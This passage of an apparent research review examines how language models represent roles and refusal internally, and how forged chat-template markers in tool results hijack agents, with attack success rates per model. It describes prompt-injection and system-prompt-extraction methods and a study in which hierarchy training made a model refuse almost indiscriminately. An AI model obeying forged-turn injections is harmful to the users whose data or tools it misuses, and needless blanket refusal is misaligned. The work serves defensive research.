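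The interventions support the same conclusion. With reasoning switched on, replacing attention's contributions just before the answer with those from a harmful prompt barely changed behaviour. Refusals of 100 harmless requests rose from 8 to 9 in Gemma 4 12B and from 7 to 9 in Qwen 3 8B. Without reasoning, they rose by 44 and 28, respectively. Later answer tokens could still attend to the original reasoning, which is presumably why the replacement had little effect.

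### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, assign the closing marker a larger role. They trained a probe on the last layer to separate refused harmful requests from ordinary answered ones, and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In poorly safety-trained models, including the DeepSeek distillations of Qwen and Llama, the refusal score rose during the reasoning, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the template tokens that end it, a drop they call the refusal cliff. Models with better safety records, such as Phi-4 and the reasoning version of Qwen 3, showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues conclude that in the poorly safety-trained models, an intention to refuse is present during the reasoning but suppressed at the end.

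The drop is weak evidence for this, since an accurate probe must give a low score just before a compliant answer. The high scores during the reasoning are more interesting, but they are as ambiguous as Leong and colleagues' probe score, because the probe may be detecting a harmful topic rather than an intention to refuse.

The sampling results make this second reading more likely. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, some reasoning texts commit the model to compliance from the first sentence. If the refusal score stays high throughout such a text and falls only at the closing marker, the score can't be measuring what the model is going to do. Running the probe on the texts collected by Yamaguchi and colleagues would show whether the score follows this pattern.

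Yin and colleagues also offer causal evidence. They identified attention heads whose output at the closing tokens lowered the refusal score, and disabling 3% of heads reduced harmful answers to below 10%. These heads do affect refusal, but the researchers disabled them throughout the text, so the fall in harmful answers may have come from different reasoning rather than from the closing marker. It could also have come from a general tendency to refuse, which a test on harmless requests would detect. In another experiment, they cut the reasoning short and inserted the closing marker early. The refusal score then dropped less and the models refused more often, which suggests that the later reasoning had contributed to their compliance.

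The size of the drop was nevertheless useful for choosing training data. From about 40,000 safety examples, Yin and colleagues selected the 700 on which the score fell furthest. Training on these reduced harmful answers to direct requests from 32.0% to 5.0% in the Llama-based DeepSeek model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the Qwen-based one. Training on the full set reduced them to 2.5% and 1.0%.

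## How does a model represent who is speaking?

A chat model should act on "send me the file" if the user wrote it, but not if it appears in a web page that a tool fetched. The template distinguishes the two with role markers, but only at the start and end of each message. In the middle of a long web page, the model can use attention to carry the role forward from the opening marker, or it can infer the role from the text itself.

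The way a passage is written usually indicates its role. Users ask questions, assistants answer in tidy paragraphs, and the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss models is full of clipped phrases such as "Must keep it a few sentences". Style and role markers agree in nearly all training conversations, so a model that relied on style would rarely be wrong there. Ye and colleagues argue that models have learned to rely on style. They call the result role confusion, in which the model internally represents text as belonging to a different role from the one its markers assign.

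### A probe trained only on markers

To test this claim, Ye and colleagues used their role probe, which is trained on the same web passages under every role. For each model, they wrapped each of 250 passages in the markers of each of the five roles in turn, which gave about 1,250 sequences and 1.28 million tokens. The probe uses only the tokens inside the markers.

Position could still have indicated the role, because in many reasoning models the answer follows a block of reasoning, so assistant text starts later in the sequence than user text. To control for this, the researchers filled that block with random text of varying length and put matching filler before the other roles' markers.

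At each layer, the probe turns a token's hidden state $h$ into a probability for each role $r$:

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,w_r^\top h + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{\,w_{r'}^\top h + b_{r'}}}$$

Training sets the weights $w_r$ and $b_r$. A token with a user probability of 0.9 has 90% "userness", and Ye and colleagues define "toolness" and "systemness" in the same way. They mostly report scores from the middle layer and average them over tokens.

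To be accepted, a probe had to classify new web text accurately and also recognise the roles in real, correctly marked conversations. The second condition helps exclude probes that learned quirks of the artificial data. But in these conversations, style and markers indicate the same role, so the condition may also favour probes that respond to style.

### One conversation with three sets of markers

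The first tests use a conversation in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes, then where and when to plant them in Austin, Texas. They compare three versions of the conversation: one with correct markers, one with no markers, and one with everything inside user markers. The table shows how strongly each kind of text scored as its original role.

| Text and score | Correct markers | No markers | All in user markers |
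|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, scored as reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's questions, scored as user text | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Answers, scored as assistant text | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Removing the markers barely changed the scores, which should have fallen to about chance if they depended on markers alone. With everything in user markers, the reasoning scored 2% as user text, when on that assumption it should have scored close to 100%.

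Ye and colleagues conclude that markers and style activate the same internal feature, which roughly means "this is my reasoning", and that style activates it more strongly. The result is so clear partly because they used gpt-oss-20b, which they note on their project page separates all its roles especially well. Every model they tried had a strong linear separation between user and assistant text, but fewer separated reasoning from the rest.

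These tests also don't isolate the effect of style. Charles Ye explains that the full conversation went through the model in a single pass, so every token had its context. Even without markers, the reasoning came directly between a question and an answer. The model could have used that position, as well as the wording, to identify the reasoning.

### What counts as style

Rewriting the text gives better evidence. Ye and colleagues had another model write imitations of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and put them in user messages. The imitations scored 79% as reasoning, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning in the same conversations. The researchers then removed features of the style but kept the argument.

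| Change to the imitation | Score as reasoning |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Replace "we" and "us" | 75% |
| Replace the phrase "The user" | 65% |
| Replace the five most characteristic two-word phrases | 60% |
| Turn clipped fragments into ordinary sentences | 42% |
| Rewrite the style completely | 20% |

Sentence structure matters most, but replacing a single phrase also lowered the score by 14 points. The template partly explains this. Reasoning in gpt-oss-20b starts directly after a marker, so an opening "The" has no space before it, and the tokenizer gives it a different token ID from a "The" in the middle of a line. Only the version without the space strongly raises the reasoning score. Some of what Ye and colleagues call style is therefore an effect of the template on the text next to it.

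Stating that text comes from a particular role can also make a model represent it that way. Ye and colleagues put the same command into web pages with 212 different framings, including plain statements that the text came from the user and headers copied from other models' templates. Framings that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the 5% with the highest userness, a score that also predicts whether the model will carry out the command.

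### The same test on four models

Ye and colleagues tested whether the effect held beyond one conversation, using 200 real conversations from two public collections. They kept the user messages and had each tested model write new replies, so that the assistant text was in that model's own style. They then wrapped each conversation in tool markers, as if it had come from a web page. The table gives the results for the user messages.

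| Model | Userness in user markers | Userness in tool markers | Toolness in tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Assistant text changed even less in three of the four models, and 85% to 98% of its score stayed with the assistant role. The same pattern appeared from the early layers onwards, so the markers' influence doesn't seem to recover later in the network.

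The markers did have some effect. Toolness was about 5% or less with correct markers and rose to between 9% and 20% inside tool markers. Ye and colleagues describe the markers as weak offsets to a dominant style signal, which fits the numbers better than their stronger claim that the boundary between roles doesn't exist in the model's internal space.

### System text fades with distance

Position affects how strongly a model represents text as system text, much as style does for the other roles. Ye and colleagues removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and ran the result through gpt-oss-20b. Unmarked text at the very beginning scored nearly 100% as system text, and the score fell almost steadily with distance from the start. When they inserted the model's standard system message at token 100, with its proper markers, it scored about 5%, much like the unmarked text just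 before it. The score also dropped quickly when the system message was in its usual place at the start.

This could explain why models follow long system messages less reliably. If the later instructions in a message no longer register as system text, the model has no basis for ranking them above the user's. But gpt-oss-20b normally gets its system message first, so its training may never have included one at token 100. The probe had also learned from marked system text with filler in front of it, so the markers must leave some trace away from the start, even if it was too weak to show up in these conversations. Ye and colleagues tested only one model here and say that system-message training varies a great deal between models.

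### Shortcuts that models learn for roles

A year earlier, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, had found a similar effect of position in models' behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples in which the system message set a task and the user's message was only material for it. One task was to classify the answer to a question as a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. If the user wrote "What if humans could live forever?", the correct output was "Hypothetical", not an answer to the question. The examples contained no attacks, so the model couldn't learn to resist attacks by memorising their wording.

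The fine-tuned model did resist many attacks. It withstood 90% of one set of attempts to extract the system message, up from 10%, but only 33% of a harder set, up from 4%. Its failures showed that it had learned to recognize the kinds of tasks that training had placed in system messages. In one, the system message set a password check and the user asked for a grammar check. The model did the grammar check, which resembled those tasks.

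Wang and colleagues then swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples. The outputs should have changed if the model relied on the messages' roles, but they stayed largely the same because the model was using the type of task to identify the role.

Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance on the harder set to 96%, but further testing found a second shortcut. The model now prioritized whatever text came first, so it failed when general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the real task in the system message. In one test, where the user's message tried to make the model output a particular word, inserting just a few of these sentences cut its accuracy from 100% to below 50%.

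The meaning of those sentences might have distracted the model, so one version of the experiment used empty tokens instead. Another left the text alone and changed only the position numbers that mark where each token stands. In both versions, the model gradually stopped treating the system task as an instruction. This is causal evidence that distance from the start matters in itself.

Wang and colleagues suspect that models rely on such shortcuts because markers are a weak signal. General training text contains few markers, whereas models already treat the first tokens of any sequence differently. Also training the markers' own vectors raised resistance on the harder extraction set only from 33% to 35%.

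Their training data was small and always put the system message first, so the results show what fine-tuning can teach, not how common these shortcuts are in released models. However, a test on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, gives a reason to worry about training models to follow the instruction hierarchy. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, and the researchers added a sentence lifting that restriction to either the system message or the user's message. The model should follow the added sentence only when it is in the system message. The original model refused 74% of the time when the sentence was in the system message and 100% when it was in the user's. After fine-tuning on data built to teach the hierarchy, it refused more than 99% of the time in both cases, so the training had made it stricter and less sensitive to the source of the sentence.

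### From a probe's score to a belief

Ye and colleagues often describe a high score as what the model "believes" about a token. The experiments show that style affects the score, but not that the model represents style and markers as a single feature.

Suppose, in a made-up two-dimensional example, that reasoning markers shift a hidden state by (2, 0) and reasoning style shifts it by (3, 12). The two shifts have a cosine similarity of only 0.24, and a later layer that used the second coordinate could easily distinguish them. But a probe trained on markers reads only the first coordinate, which is 2 for the markers and 3 for the style, so style looks like a stronger version of the same signal.

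Ye and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in a footnote, where they say the two are the same only "up to overlapping linear projections". Training on web text keeps the probe from learning style, but its score will still rise if conversational style happens to shift hidden states along the probe's direction.

Researchers could train a second probe to test whether the model still represents the markers when the style of the text contradicts them. The training data would be the same reasoning-style text placed in reasoning markers and in user markers. If the probe could then identify the markers around new reasoning-style text, the model would have kept the information that role confusion supposedly erases. The rise in toolness inside tool markers suggests that the probe would succeed at least partly.

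The probes are also linear, so they would miss a role that the model stores in a nonlinear form, and the four tested models have only 20 to 120 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues defend the probes by pointing out that markers, style and plain-text claims all move the same score, and that the score predicts behaviour. An arbitrary direction would be unlikely to do all of this, but the direction they found could still be a by-product of whatever the model actually uses.

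### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Mogford, a professional AI security tester, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. He then tested whether the model acts on the role that the probe reads. He took 16 harmful questions, each followed by fake reasoning that justified an answer, either in the model's own style or in a neutral one. If the model does act on that role, steering along the probe's reasoning direction should change how often it complies.

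Steering changed the probe's score but not the model's behaviour. As a control, Mogford then steered along the difference between successful and refused attempts. This direction should have affected compliance, but pushing towards compliance changed the success rate of the neutral versions only from 25% to 19%, and pushing towards refusal changed that of the styled versions from 75% to 62%. His setup evidently had too little power to detect an effect, so he withdrew his first conclusion that the role score did not influence behaviour.

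Patching had a stronger effect but couldn't isolate the cause. Replacing the hidden states of the styled reasoning with those of the neutral version cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but so did a random change of the same size. Mogford had only indirect evidence that the role score isn't the cause. About 95% of the difference between the styled and neutral versions lay outside the probe's role directions, and the score no longer predicted success when he compared only texts of the same style.

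The first clue is weaker than it sounds because the role directions span only four dimensions of a space with thousands. They would capture very little of a random difference, so capturing 5% may be a lot. The second clue is based on only 16 questions.

In his reply, charlescye agrees that the probe's directions are "downstream measurements" of the role feature and not the vector that drives behaviour. His team's steering results looked good at first but weren't robust. He says the paper's causal claim is about role confusion itself, for which the score is only a proxy, and defends it with an argument borrowed from economics. In the test with 212 framings, only the framing of a fixed command varies, and userness rises and falls with compliance. Compliance comes later, so it can't have caused the userness. A hidden third factor would have to vary with real role markers, respond to false claims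 about the speaker, and influence compliance, and he argues that anything that does all three is either the role or part of it.

The argument works only if the framing affects compliance solely through the role the model assigns to the text. A header copied from another template might also raise compliance by making a command stand out from the page around it. The argument also uses "role" too broadly, because a feature that marks text as something to act on would meet all three conditions without representing who wrote it. The model might then represent the command as coming from a web page and still treat it as an instruction.

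### Do models misperceive roles or disobey them?

When a model follows the user over the system message, it may have failed to represent which text came from the system, or it may have represented that distinction but given it too little weight. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to perception, the first explanation. The output alone can't show which explanation is right, but comparing conditions gives some indication.

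Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as replying in JSON (a data format) and replying in plain prose. Each of the eight models they tested followed an instruction at least 94% of the time when it appeared alone. When the system message contained one instruction and the user's message contained the other, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10% in Llama 3.1 8B to 96%.

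The researchers also put both instructions in the user's message and measured how often the model followed the first instead of the second. Moving the first instruction to the system message raised that rate by 45 percentage points in Gemma 4 31B and 20 in gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 29 in Llama 3.1 8B. A model that couldn't tell system text from user text should show no difference, so Llama apparently does distinguish them but gives the instruction less weight in the system message. However, the move also puts a message boundary between the two instructions, which might affect the result regardless of the roles. Putting the instructions in two separate user messages would be a better control.

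In Gemma 3 27B, whose template has no system role and adds system text to the user's message, the difference was only 2 points. The model mentioned the contradiction in 34% of its replies, so mentioning a conflict doesn't mean following the system text.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also probed the final prompt position in Llama 3.1 8B and predicted which of the conflicting instructions the model would follow with 97% accuracy, weighting both outcomes equally. A classifier given only the instructions and their phrasing in the prompt reached 80%. They report 95% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 93% for gpt-oss-20b, but they probed Qwen at the last token of its reply, when it had finished answering, and gpt-oss-20b at the first, when it had already begun. Even the Llama result is weak evidence about how the model represents roles, since the final position has to prepare the reply however the model settled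 the conflict.

Their steering results show that a direction can predict a model's behavior well without having much causal effect on it. Three standard ways of fitting the probe to Llama all separated the outcomes well but gave very different directions, with average cosines between 0.02 and 0.30. On four of the conflicts, steering along the direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance with the system only from 13% to 16%. Steering along the average of four separate probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53%.

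For list formats and opening words, the averaged direction made the model follow the system message's instruction more, whichever of the two instructions that was. For JSON and verb tense, it did so in only one of the two arrangements, so the vector may promote a kind of output rather than the system role. The system message also always came first, so a vector that promotes the earlier instruction would have much the same effect.

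In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) studied the same Llama model with 120,000 conflicting prompts. Some set a system instruction against a user instruction, while others put both instructions in the user's message and presented one as backed by a chief executive, a scientific journal or a majority of professionals. Probes could decode the outcome by about layer 10 of 32, and the directions for system-user conflicts were nearly at right angles to those for the social claims. The model evidently handles the system role differently from other kinds of authority.

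Zeng also measured how strongly each instruction, through attention, pushed the model towards the first word of its reply. The two instructions pushed in opposite directions in 26% of system-user conflicts and 16% of conflicts involving a majority. When they did, the system instruction supported the chosen word only 11% of the time, while the majority's instruction supported it 72% of the time. Zeng concludes that the model detects conflicts with the system message but doesn't resolve them in the system message's favour. However, opposite pushes are weak evidence of detection, because two instructions that call for different words will produce them whether or not the model represents a conflict.

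Zeng then tried to make the model treat system messages more like majority opinions by adding a vector, the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of prompt. On a question about China's capital, the answers got shorter whether the system or the user had asked for brevity. Zeng thinks the vector strengthens instruction-following regardless of role, but a general tendency towards shorter answers would explain the result just as well.

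Ye and colleagues tested their account on 160 conflicts between system and user instructions in gpt-oss-20b. The ratio of systemness to userness, measured before the reply began, predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction over the system's. Its predictive score was 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for prompt length in tokens. Misperception may therefore contribute to these failures, but the role scores leave much of the outcome unexplained.

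None of these studies ran role probes on Llama 3.1 8B, the model that follows system messages least. Its system messages in these tests were short and came at the start, where gpt-oss-20b represents system text most strongly. If probes also score Llama's system messages as system text, and it still follows the user's messages over them, then it represents their role correctly but does not obey them. If they score as user text, that would be evidence that Llama, too, mistakes system text for user text, although its behaviour currently suggests otherwise.

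## Does a role marker get its authority from its token or from its text?

An attacker who controls a web page can write a command that sounds like the user, and can also type an imitation of the template's markers so that the tool's output seems to end and a more authoritative message seems to begin. *ChatInject* (2025) showed that imitating the markers makes injected commands more effective. Zhan and colleagues cite its result on AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with tools, where the attack success rate rose from 5.18% to 32.05%. The gain was small for Grok-2, an xAI model whose template has only a light separator between messages.

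A forged marker could have this effect because of its spelling, or because the tokenizer turns that spelling into a reserved token. *ChatInject* also tried a template written in look-alike characters, and success on Qwen 3 fell from 54.8% to 17.5%. But the substitution changes the spelling and also stops the tokenizer from producing the reserved tokens, so the drop fits either explanation. Zhan and colleagues separated the two explanations by keeping the characters fixed and changing only the tokens.

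### One text, two encodings

Their main experiments use InjecAgent, a collection of test cases for models that call tools. Each case gives the model a user's task and a simulated tool result containing an attacker's instruction. In the direct-harm cases the instruction asks for a harmful action, and in the data-stealing cases it asks for the user's data. The attack succeeds if the model's next step calls the tool that the attacker named. The forged text closes the tool's output, opens a system message with the instruction, and then opens a user message. Zhan and colleagues compared four versions of each case:

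- **Reserved:** the forged markers reach the model as reserved tokens.
- **Split:** the same characters reach the model as ordinary tokens.
- **Matched:** the markers stay reserved, but ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result break into extra pieces, so that the prompt has as many tokens as the split version.
- **Plain text:** role labels in ordinary words replace the markers.

The matched version is there because splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens to the prompt, and an unusual token sequence might disturb a model on its own. The disturbance should be small, since Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) found in *Broken Tokens?* that models handle text well even when it is split into pieces they never saw in training, which they seem to process as misspellings. If the unusual pieces do weaken the attack, they weaken it in the matched version and make the measured effect of the reserved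 tokens smaller.

Zhan and colleagues call that effect the **identity gap**:

$$\Delta = \text{ASR}(\text{matched}) - \text{ASR}(\text{split})$$

The matched and split versions of each prompt have the same characters and the same number of tokens, but only the matched version has reserved markers. On the direct-harm cases, the attack success rate (ASR) against GLM-4.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 71.1% with the matched version and 11.1% with the split version, a gap of 60.0 percentage points.

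The table gives success rates in per cent and gaps in percentage points, from 400 cases per row. Zhan and colleagues computed the gaps before rounding the rates.

| Attack | Model | Plain text | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Direct harm | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Direct harm | GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
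| Direct harm | Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Data stealing | Qwen3-8B | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| Data stealing | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| Data stealing | GLM-4.5 | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Data stealing | Seed-OSS-36B | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |

The reserved and matched columns never differ by more than 1.7 points, so the extra tokens barely weaken the attack. In Llama, GLM and ByteDance's Seed-OSS, the reserved tokens account for most of the attack's effect. Against Llama, the split template is even less effective than plain text.

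Qwen3-8B is the exception. Its data-stealing gap is indistinguishable from zero. Its direct-harm gap was significant in all five runs on the first sample of cases, but not in every run on two other samples. A test on all 510 cases in the benchmark confirmed the direct-harm gap, at 7.1 points.

The matched version puts its extra tokens well before the first marker, while splitting a marker disturbs the marker itself. Zhan and colleagues therefore also split the ordinary text directly before or directly after the markers. Splitting the text before them made hardly any difference. Splitting the text after them lowered the attacker's success by 14.5 points on Llama's direct-harm cases, so some of Llama's gap may come from disruption next to the marker. Llama's gap was still 44.1 points against this stricter control.

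The gap also appears on AgentDojo, where an attack counts as successful only if the model completes the attacker's task. Across 409 combinations of user task and injected task, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. In a banking test, attacks on Llama succeeded 19.1% of the time in the matched version and 6.7% in the split version. The gaps are smaller partly because these attacks succeed less often overall.

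### What the spelling contributes

The split version has no reserved tokens in the forged text, so any advantage it has over plain text must come from the markers' appearance. On Qwen3-8B that advantage is 55 points for direct harm, far more than the identity gap of 8. The attack on this model is sensitive to the markers' exact spelling. When Zhan and colleagues changed the capitalisation of one letter in each split marker, the attack lost 39 points on Qwen3-8B but shifted by less than 5 points in either direction on Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS.

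Closer resemblance to the real marker raises success in one of the two smallest models and lowers it in the other. On Qwen3-8B, success rises from 20.4% with plain text to 39.6% with made-up markers of the right length and 74.7% with the real markers split. On Llama, it falls from 52.0% to 46.1% to 40.2% across the same three conditions. Perhaps Llama treats a split marker as quoted code, which belongs in a tool result, but the experiment doesn't test this.

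Qwen can recognise a role marker without its reserved token, but only when the marker's text is split into its usual ordinary tokens, which the model is likely to have seen together. When Zhan and colleagues instead split each marker into single characters, leaving the text unchanged, the direct-harm gap on Qwen3-8B grew from 8.1 to 54.2 points, measured against a control with the same number of extra tokens.

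### Recognising a forged turn by reasoning

Qwen3-8B's template has a setting that turns off the model's reasoning. Zhan and colleagues ran the direct-harm cases both ways.

| Setting | Reserved | Matched | Split | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 84.3% | 83.5% | 74.7% | **8.8 points** |
| Without reasoning | 86.8% | 85.5% | 35.7% | **49.8 points** |

Turning off reasoning in Qwen cuts the split marker's effect by more than half but leaves the reserved marker's effect unchanged, which brings the gap close to those of the other families. Qwen3-32B shows the same pattern more weakly, with the gap growing from 17.6 to 34.7 points. In GLM the gap hardly changes, because the split attack rarely succeeds even with reasoning on.

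Zhan and colleagues conclude that a model acts directly on a reserved marker but must infer from the text that a split marker begins a new message, often by explicit reasoning. However, plain-text attacks also succeed far less often without reasoning. Reasoning may therefore make Qwen more likely to act on any instruction it finds in a tool result, whether or not it treats the instruction as a new message. Reading Qwen's reasoning could help decide between these explanations. If Qwen attributes the instruction to the system or the user when the markers are split, but to the web page when there are no markers, then it is recognising the forged turn.

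### Why an earlier test found no effect

In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with forged markers split into single characters. The splitting lowered the probability that the model would make the attacker's tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Removing the brackets around the markers lowered it to 0.05%. The researchers concluded that the attack depends on tag-like structure, not on special tokens.

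Yet Zhan and colleagues found that the same split lowers the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B by 54.2 points. To find out why, they applied a version of the earlier measure to their own cases. They supplied the opening of a tool call, so that the model only had to name a tool, and measured the probability of the attacker's tool among those available. Like Deng and colleagues, they kept only cases where the template attack succeeded and a plain-text attack failed. Splitting lowered the probability from 99.998% to 99.860% on Qwen, which closely reproduces the earlier result, but from 95.52% to 55.72% on Llama.

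The measure was so close to 100% on Qwen that it could hide a large change. In odds, the Qwen probability fell from about 50,000 to 1 to about 700 to 1, a factor of roughly 70. The drop in probability was much more visible on Llama, but the odds fell from about 21 to 1 to 1.3 to 1, a factor of only about 17. These conversions are rough because the percentages are averages over cases, but they show that a tiny change in probability need not mean a tiny change in the model.

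Supplying the opening of a tool call may also hide cases in which the model would have called no tool, because it makes the model name one. In the reasoning experiment, attacks with split markers succeeded in 74.7% of cases, and Qwen made no tool call in about 25%. Without reasoning, the figures were 35.7% and 64%. In nearly every failed attack, then, Qwen called no tool rather than the user's tool.

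The selection of cases doesn't explain the earlier result, since applying the same selection to the main experiment raises Qwen's direct-harm gap from 8.1 to 12.8 points. Deng and colleagues also saw a sign that splitting mattered, because the last token's attention to the injected text fell from 10.82 to 6.22 on their scale. Their evidence that tag-like structure matters still holds for Qwen, and it agrees with Zhan and colleagues' finding that the marker's spelling contributes a lot.

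### One vector at the marker

A reserved marker has its own learned vector and occupies one position, whereas its split form occupies several. To test the effect of the vector alone, Zhan and colleagues kept the reserved version's token sequence and overwrote only the input vector at each marker, so the role names, the attacker's instruction and the prompt length stayed the same. The table gives success rates on the 510 direct-harm cases, with the split version for comparison.

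| Vector at each marker position | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own reserved vector | 84.1% | 98.2% |
| The vector of another reserved token | 86.9% | 96.1% |
| The vector of the nearest ordinary token | 78.2% | 98.4% |
| The average of the vectors of the marker's split pieces | 76.9% | 58.4% |
| *Split version, for comparison* | *78.2%* | *39.8%* |

On Llama, the marker's effect evidently depends on the vector at its position. The average of the pieces' vectors occupies a single position, as the reserved token does, but it recovers less than a third of the effect lost when the marker is split. The vector of one suitable ordinary token recovers all of the loss.

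More surprisingly, the attack remains almost as strong when the replacement is another reserved token that doesn't normally begin a system message. The replacement in Llama normally marks a call to a built-in tool, and the one in Qwen marks the end of a text. So the vectors don't have to specify the role, which is still named in the prompt by an ordinary word. They may only need to mark the surrounding words as part of the template's structure.

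Changing the role name supports the same conclusion. When the forged message was labeled as coming from the user instead of the system, the identity gap changed by less than 3 points on Qwen3-8B and Llama. On GLM it was 25 points smaller, because that model accepted a split user marker much more often than a split system marker. At least in Qwen and Llama, the reserved token seems to signal the start of a new message, regardless of the speaker.

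The experiment is less informative about Qwen, where all the success rates lie within 10 points of each other. Qwen's "nearest" ordinary token is also almost at right angles to the reserved vector, with a cosine of only 0.07, so its failure as a substitute is no surprise. The Llama experiment lacks a control that replaces the reserved vector with the vector of a randomly chosen ordinary token. If that replacement also restored the attack, closeness to the reserved vector would not be the explanation, and Llama might simply respond to any single odd token beside a role name.

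### What instruction tuning adds

If the authority of the reserved vector comes from chat training, base models should lack it. Zhan and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. They couldn't count tool calls because base models don't end their turn. Instead, they supplied the opening of a tool call and subtracted the logit, or raw score, for the first token of the user's tool from the logit for the first token of the attacker's tool. The table shows how much higher this difference was in the matched version than in the split one. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the attacker's tool by about 2.7.

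| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 | +7.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 | +1.14 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 | +2.92 |

Instruction tuning shifts all three models towards the reserved marker, while the base models have at most a slight bias towards it. The effect of the extra tokens barely changes, so the shift isn't just greater sensitivity to how the text is split into tokens. Zhan and colleagues attribute it to the training data, where reserved markers appear only at the actual start or end of a message, so the markers' vectors can come to signal that a new message with instructions has started.

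The direction of the change supports this explanation better than its size does. Tuned Seed-OSS has a gap of only 0.33 on this measure, but a gap of 58.6 points in successful attacks. This measure, like the one applied to Deng and colleagues' result, can't show whether the model would have called a tool at all. The supplied opening follows Qwen's format, which isn't Seed-OSS's own. The comparison also leaves out Llama and GLM, two of the families with the largest gaps.

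### Can style still outweigh markers?

According to Ye and colleagues, role markers only weakly offset the effect of style on how a model represents roles. This seems hard to reconcile with an attack on Llama that loses most of its effectiveness when the markers are written without their reserved tokens.

Part of the conflict arises because the models received different tokens. In Ye and colleagues' test, tool markers enclosed text in the style of a user or an assistant. In the reserved version of Zhan and colleagues' attack, the token sequence closes the tool's output and opens a system message, just as it would if the application had put one there. The markers therefore no longer assign the instruction to a tool. A model that obeys the instruction has followed its markers correctly and cannot detect that an attacker typed them. Role confusion can arise only in the split and plain-text versions,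 which succeed less often on Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS.

The two groups also measured different things. Ye and colleagues averaged a role score over the words inside a message, excluding the markers, while Zhan and colleagues counted actions. Later positions can attend to the hidden states at a marker, so a boundary could strongly affect the model's next action without much changing the role score of the words that follow.

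The two studies also tested different models. Their only shared family is Qwen 3, in which Ye and colleagues used the 30-billion-parameter model and Zhan and colleagues used the 8- and 32-billion-parameter ones. Both found that text matters most in that family. In the role-score test, user messages kept most of their score when placed inside tool markers. In the attack, the spelling of the split markers contributed more than the reserved tokens did. But these findings agree only loosely, because "text" means the style of a whole message in the role-score test and the characters of the marker in the attack.

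Other studies suggest that markers influence models even when the text stays the same. *The Self-Correction Illusion* put the same wrong calculation under different role markers and found that the role label affected whether models explicitly flagged the error. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) varied a passage's role (instruction or data) independently of its format (such as plain or quoted). Probes trained on one pairing of role and format still identified the role when the pairing was reversed, scoring 0.92 in both models tested, where 0.5 is chance. A baseline that saw only the structure scored 0.51. A model can evidently track a passage's role when the format suggests the opposite role, although quotation marks are a much cruder cue than a speaker's style.

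Models may use two signals, which would reconcile the two main findings. Style would largely determine which role's text a passage resembles in the hidden states, while a reserved boundary would mark the start of a new message and trigger a response. The weight of each signal would depend on the model family, with Qwen relying more on text and Llama more on the boundary. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which tests it directly. The small effect of the role name in Qwen and Llama supports it, since a boundary that works under either name does not mainly identify the speaker. But Ye and colleagues' role scores also predicted which injected commands gpt-oss-20b would carry out, so in that model, at least, the signal that reflects style is also related to action.

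A direct test would make both measurements in one experiment. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) offers a design for this in a toy setting, with an artificial vocabulary that includes real and fake boundary tokens. One attack adds a fake boundary that names another role but follows it with content typical of the true role. Another adds the same boundary and follows it with content typical of the false role. The style of the content and the presence of a boundary can therefore vary separately.

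Researchers could test full-sized models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b) by putting the same command in a tool result in two styles, one typical of a user and one typical of a document. They would test each style with no forged boundary, with a forged boundary split into ordinary tokens, and with one made of reserved tokens, adding ordinary tokens to keep the length equal. They would record the command's role score and whether the model carried it out. If there are two signals, a reserved boundary should make Llama obey far more often but change the role score only a little, while style should change the role score a lot but have little effect on obedience. If the reserved boundary raises the score as much as it raises obedience, Llama has a single role signal that its markers control, and the finding that markers are weak offsets doesn't extend to it.

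## How do attacks exploit the template?

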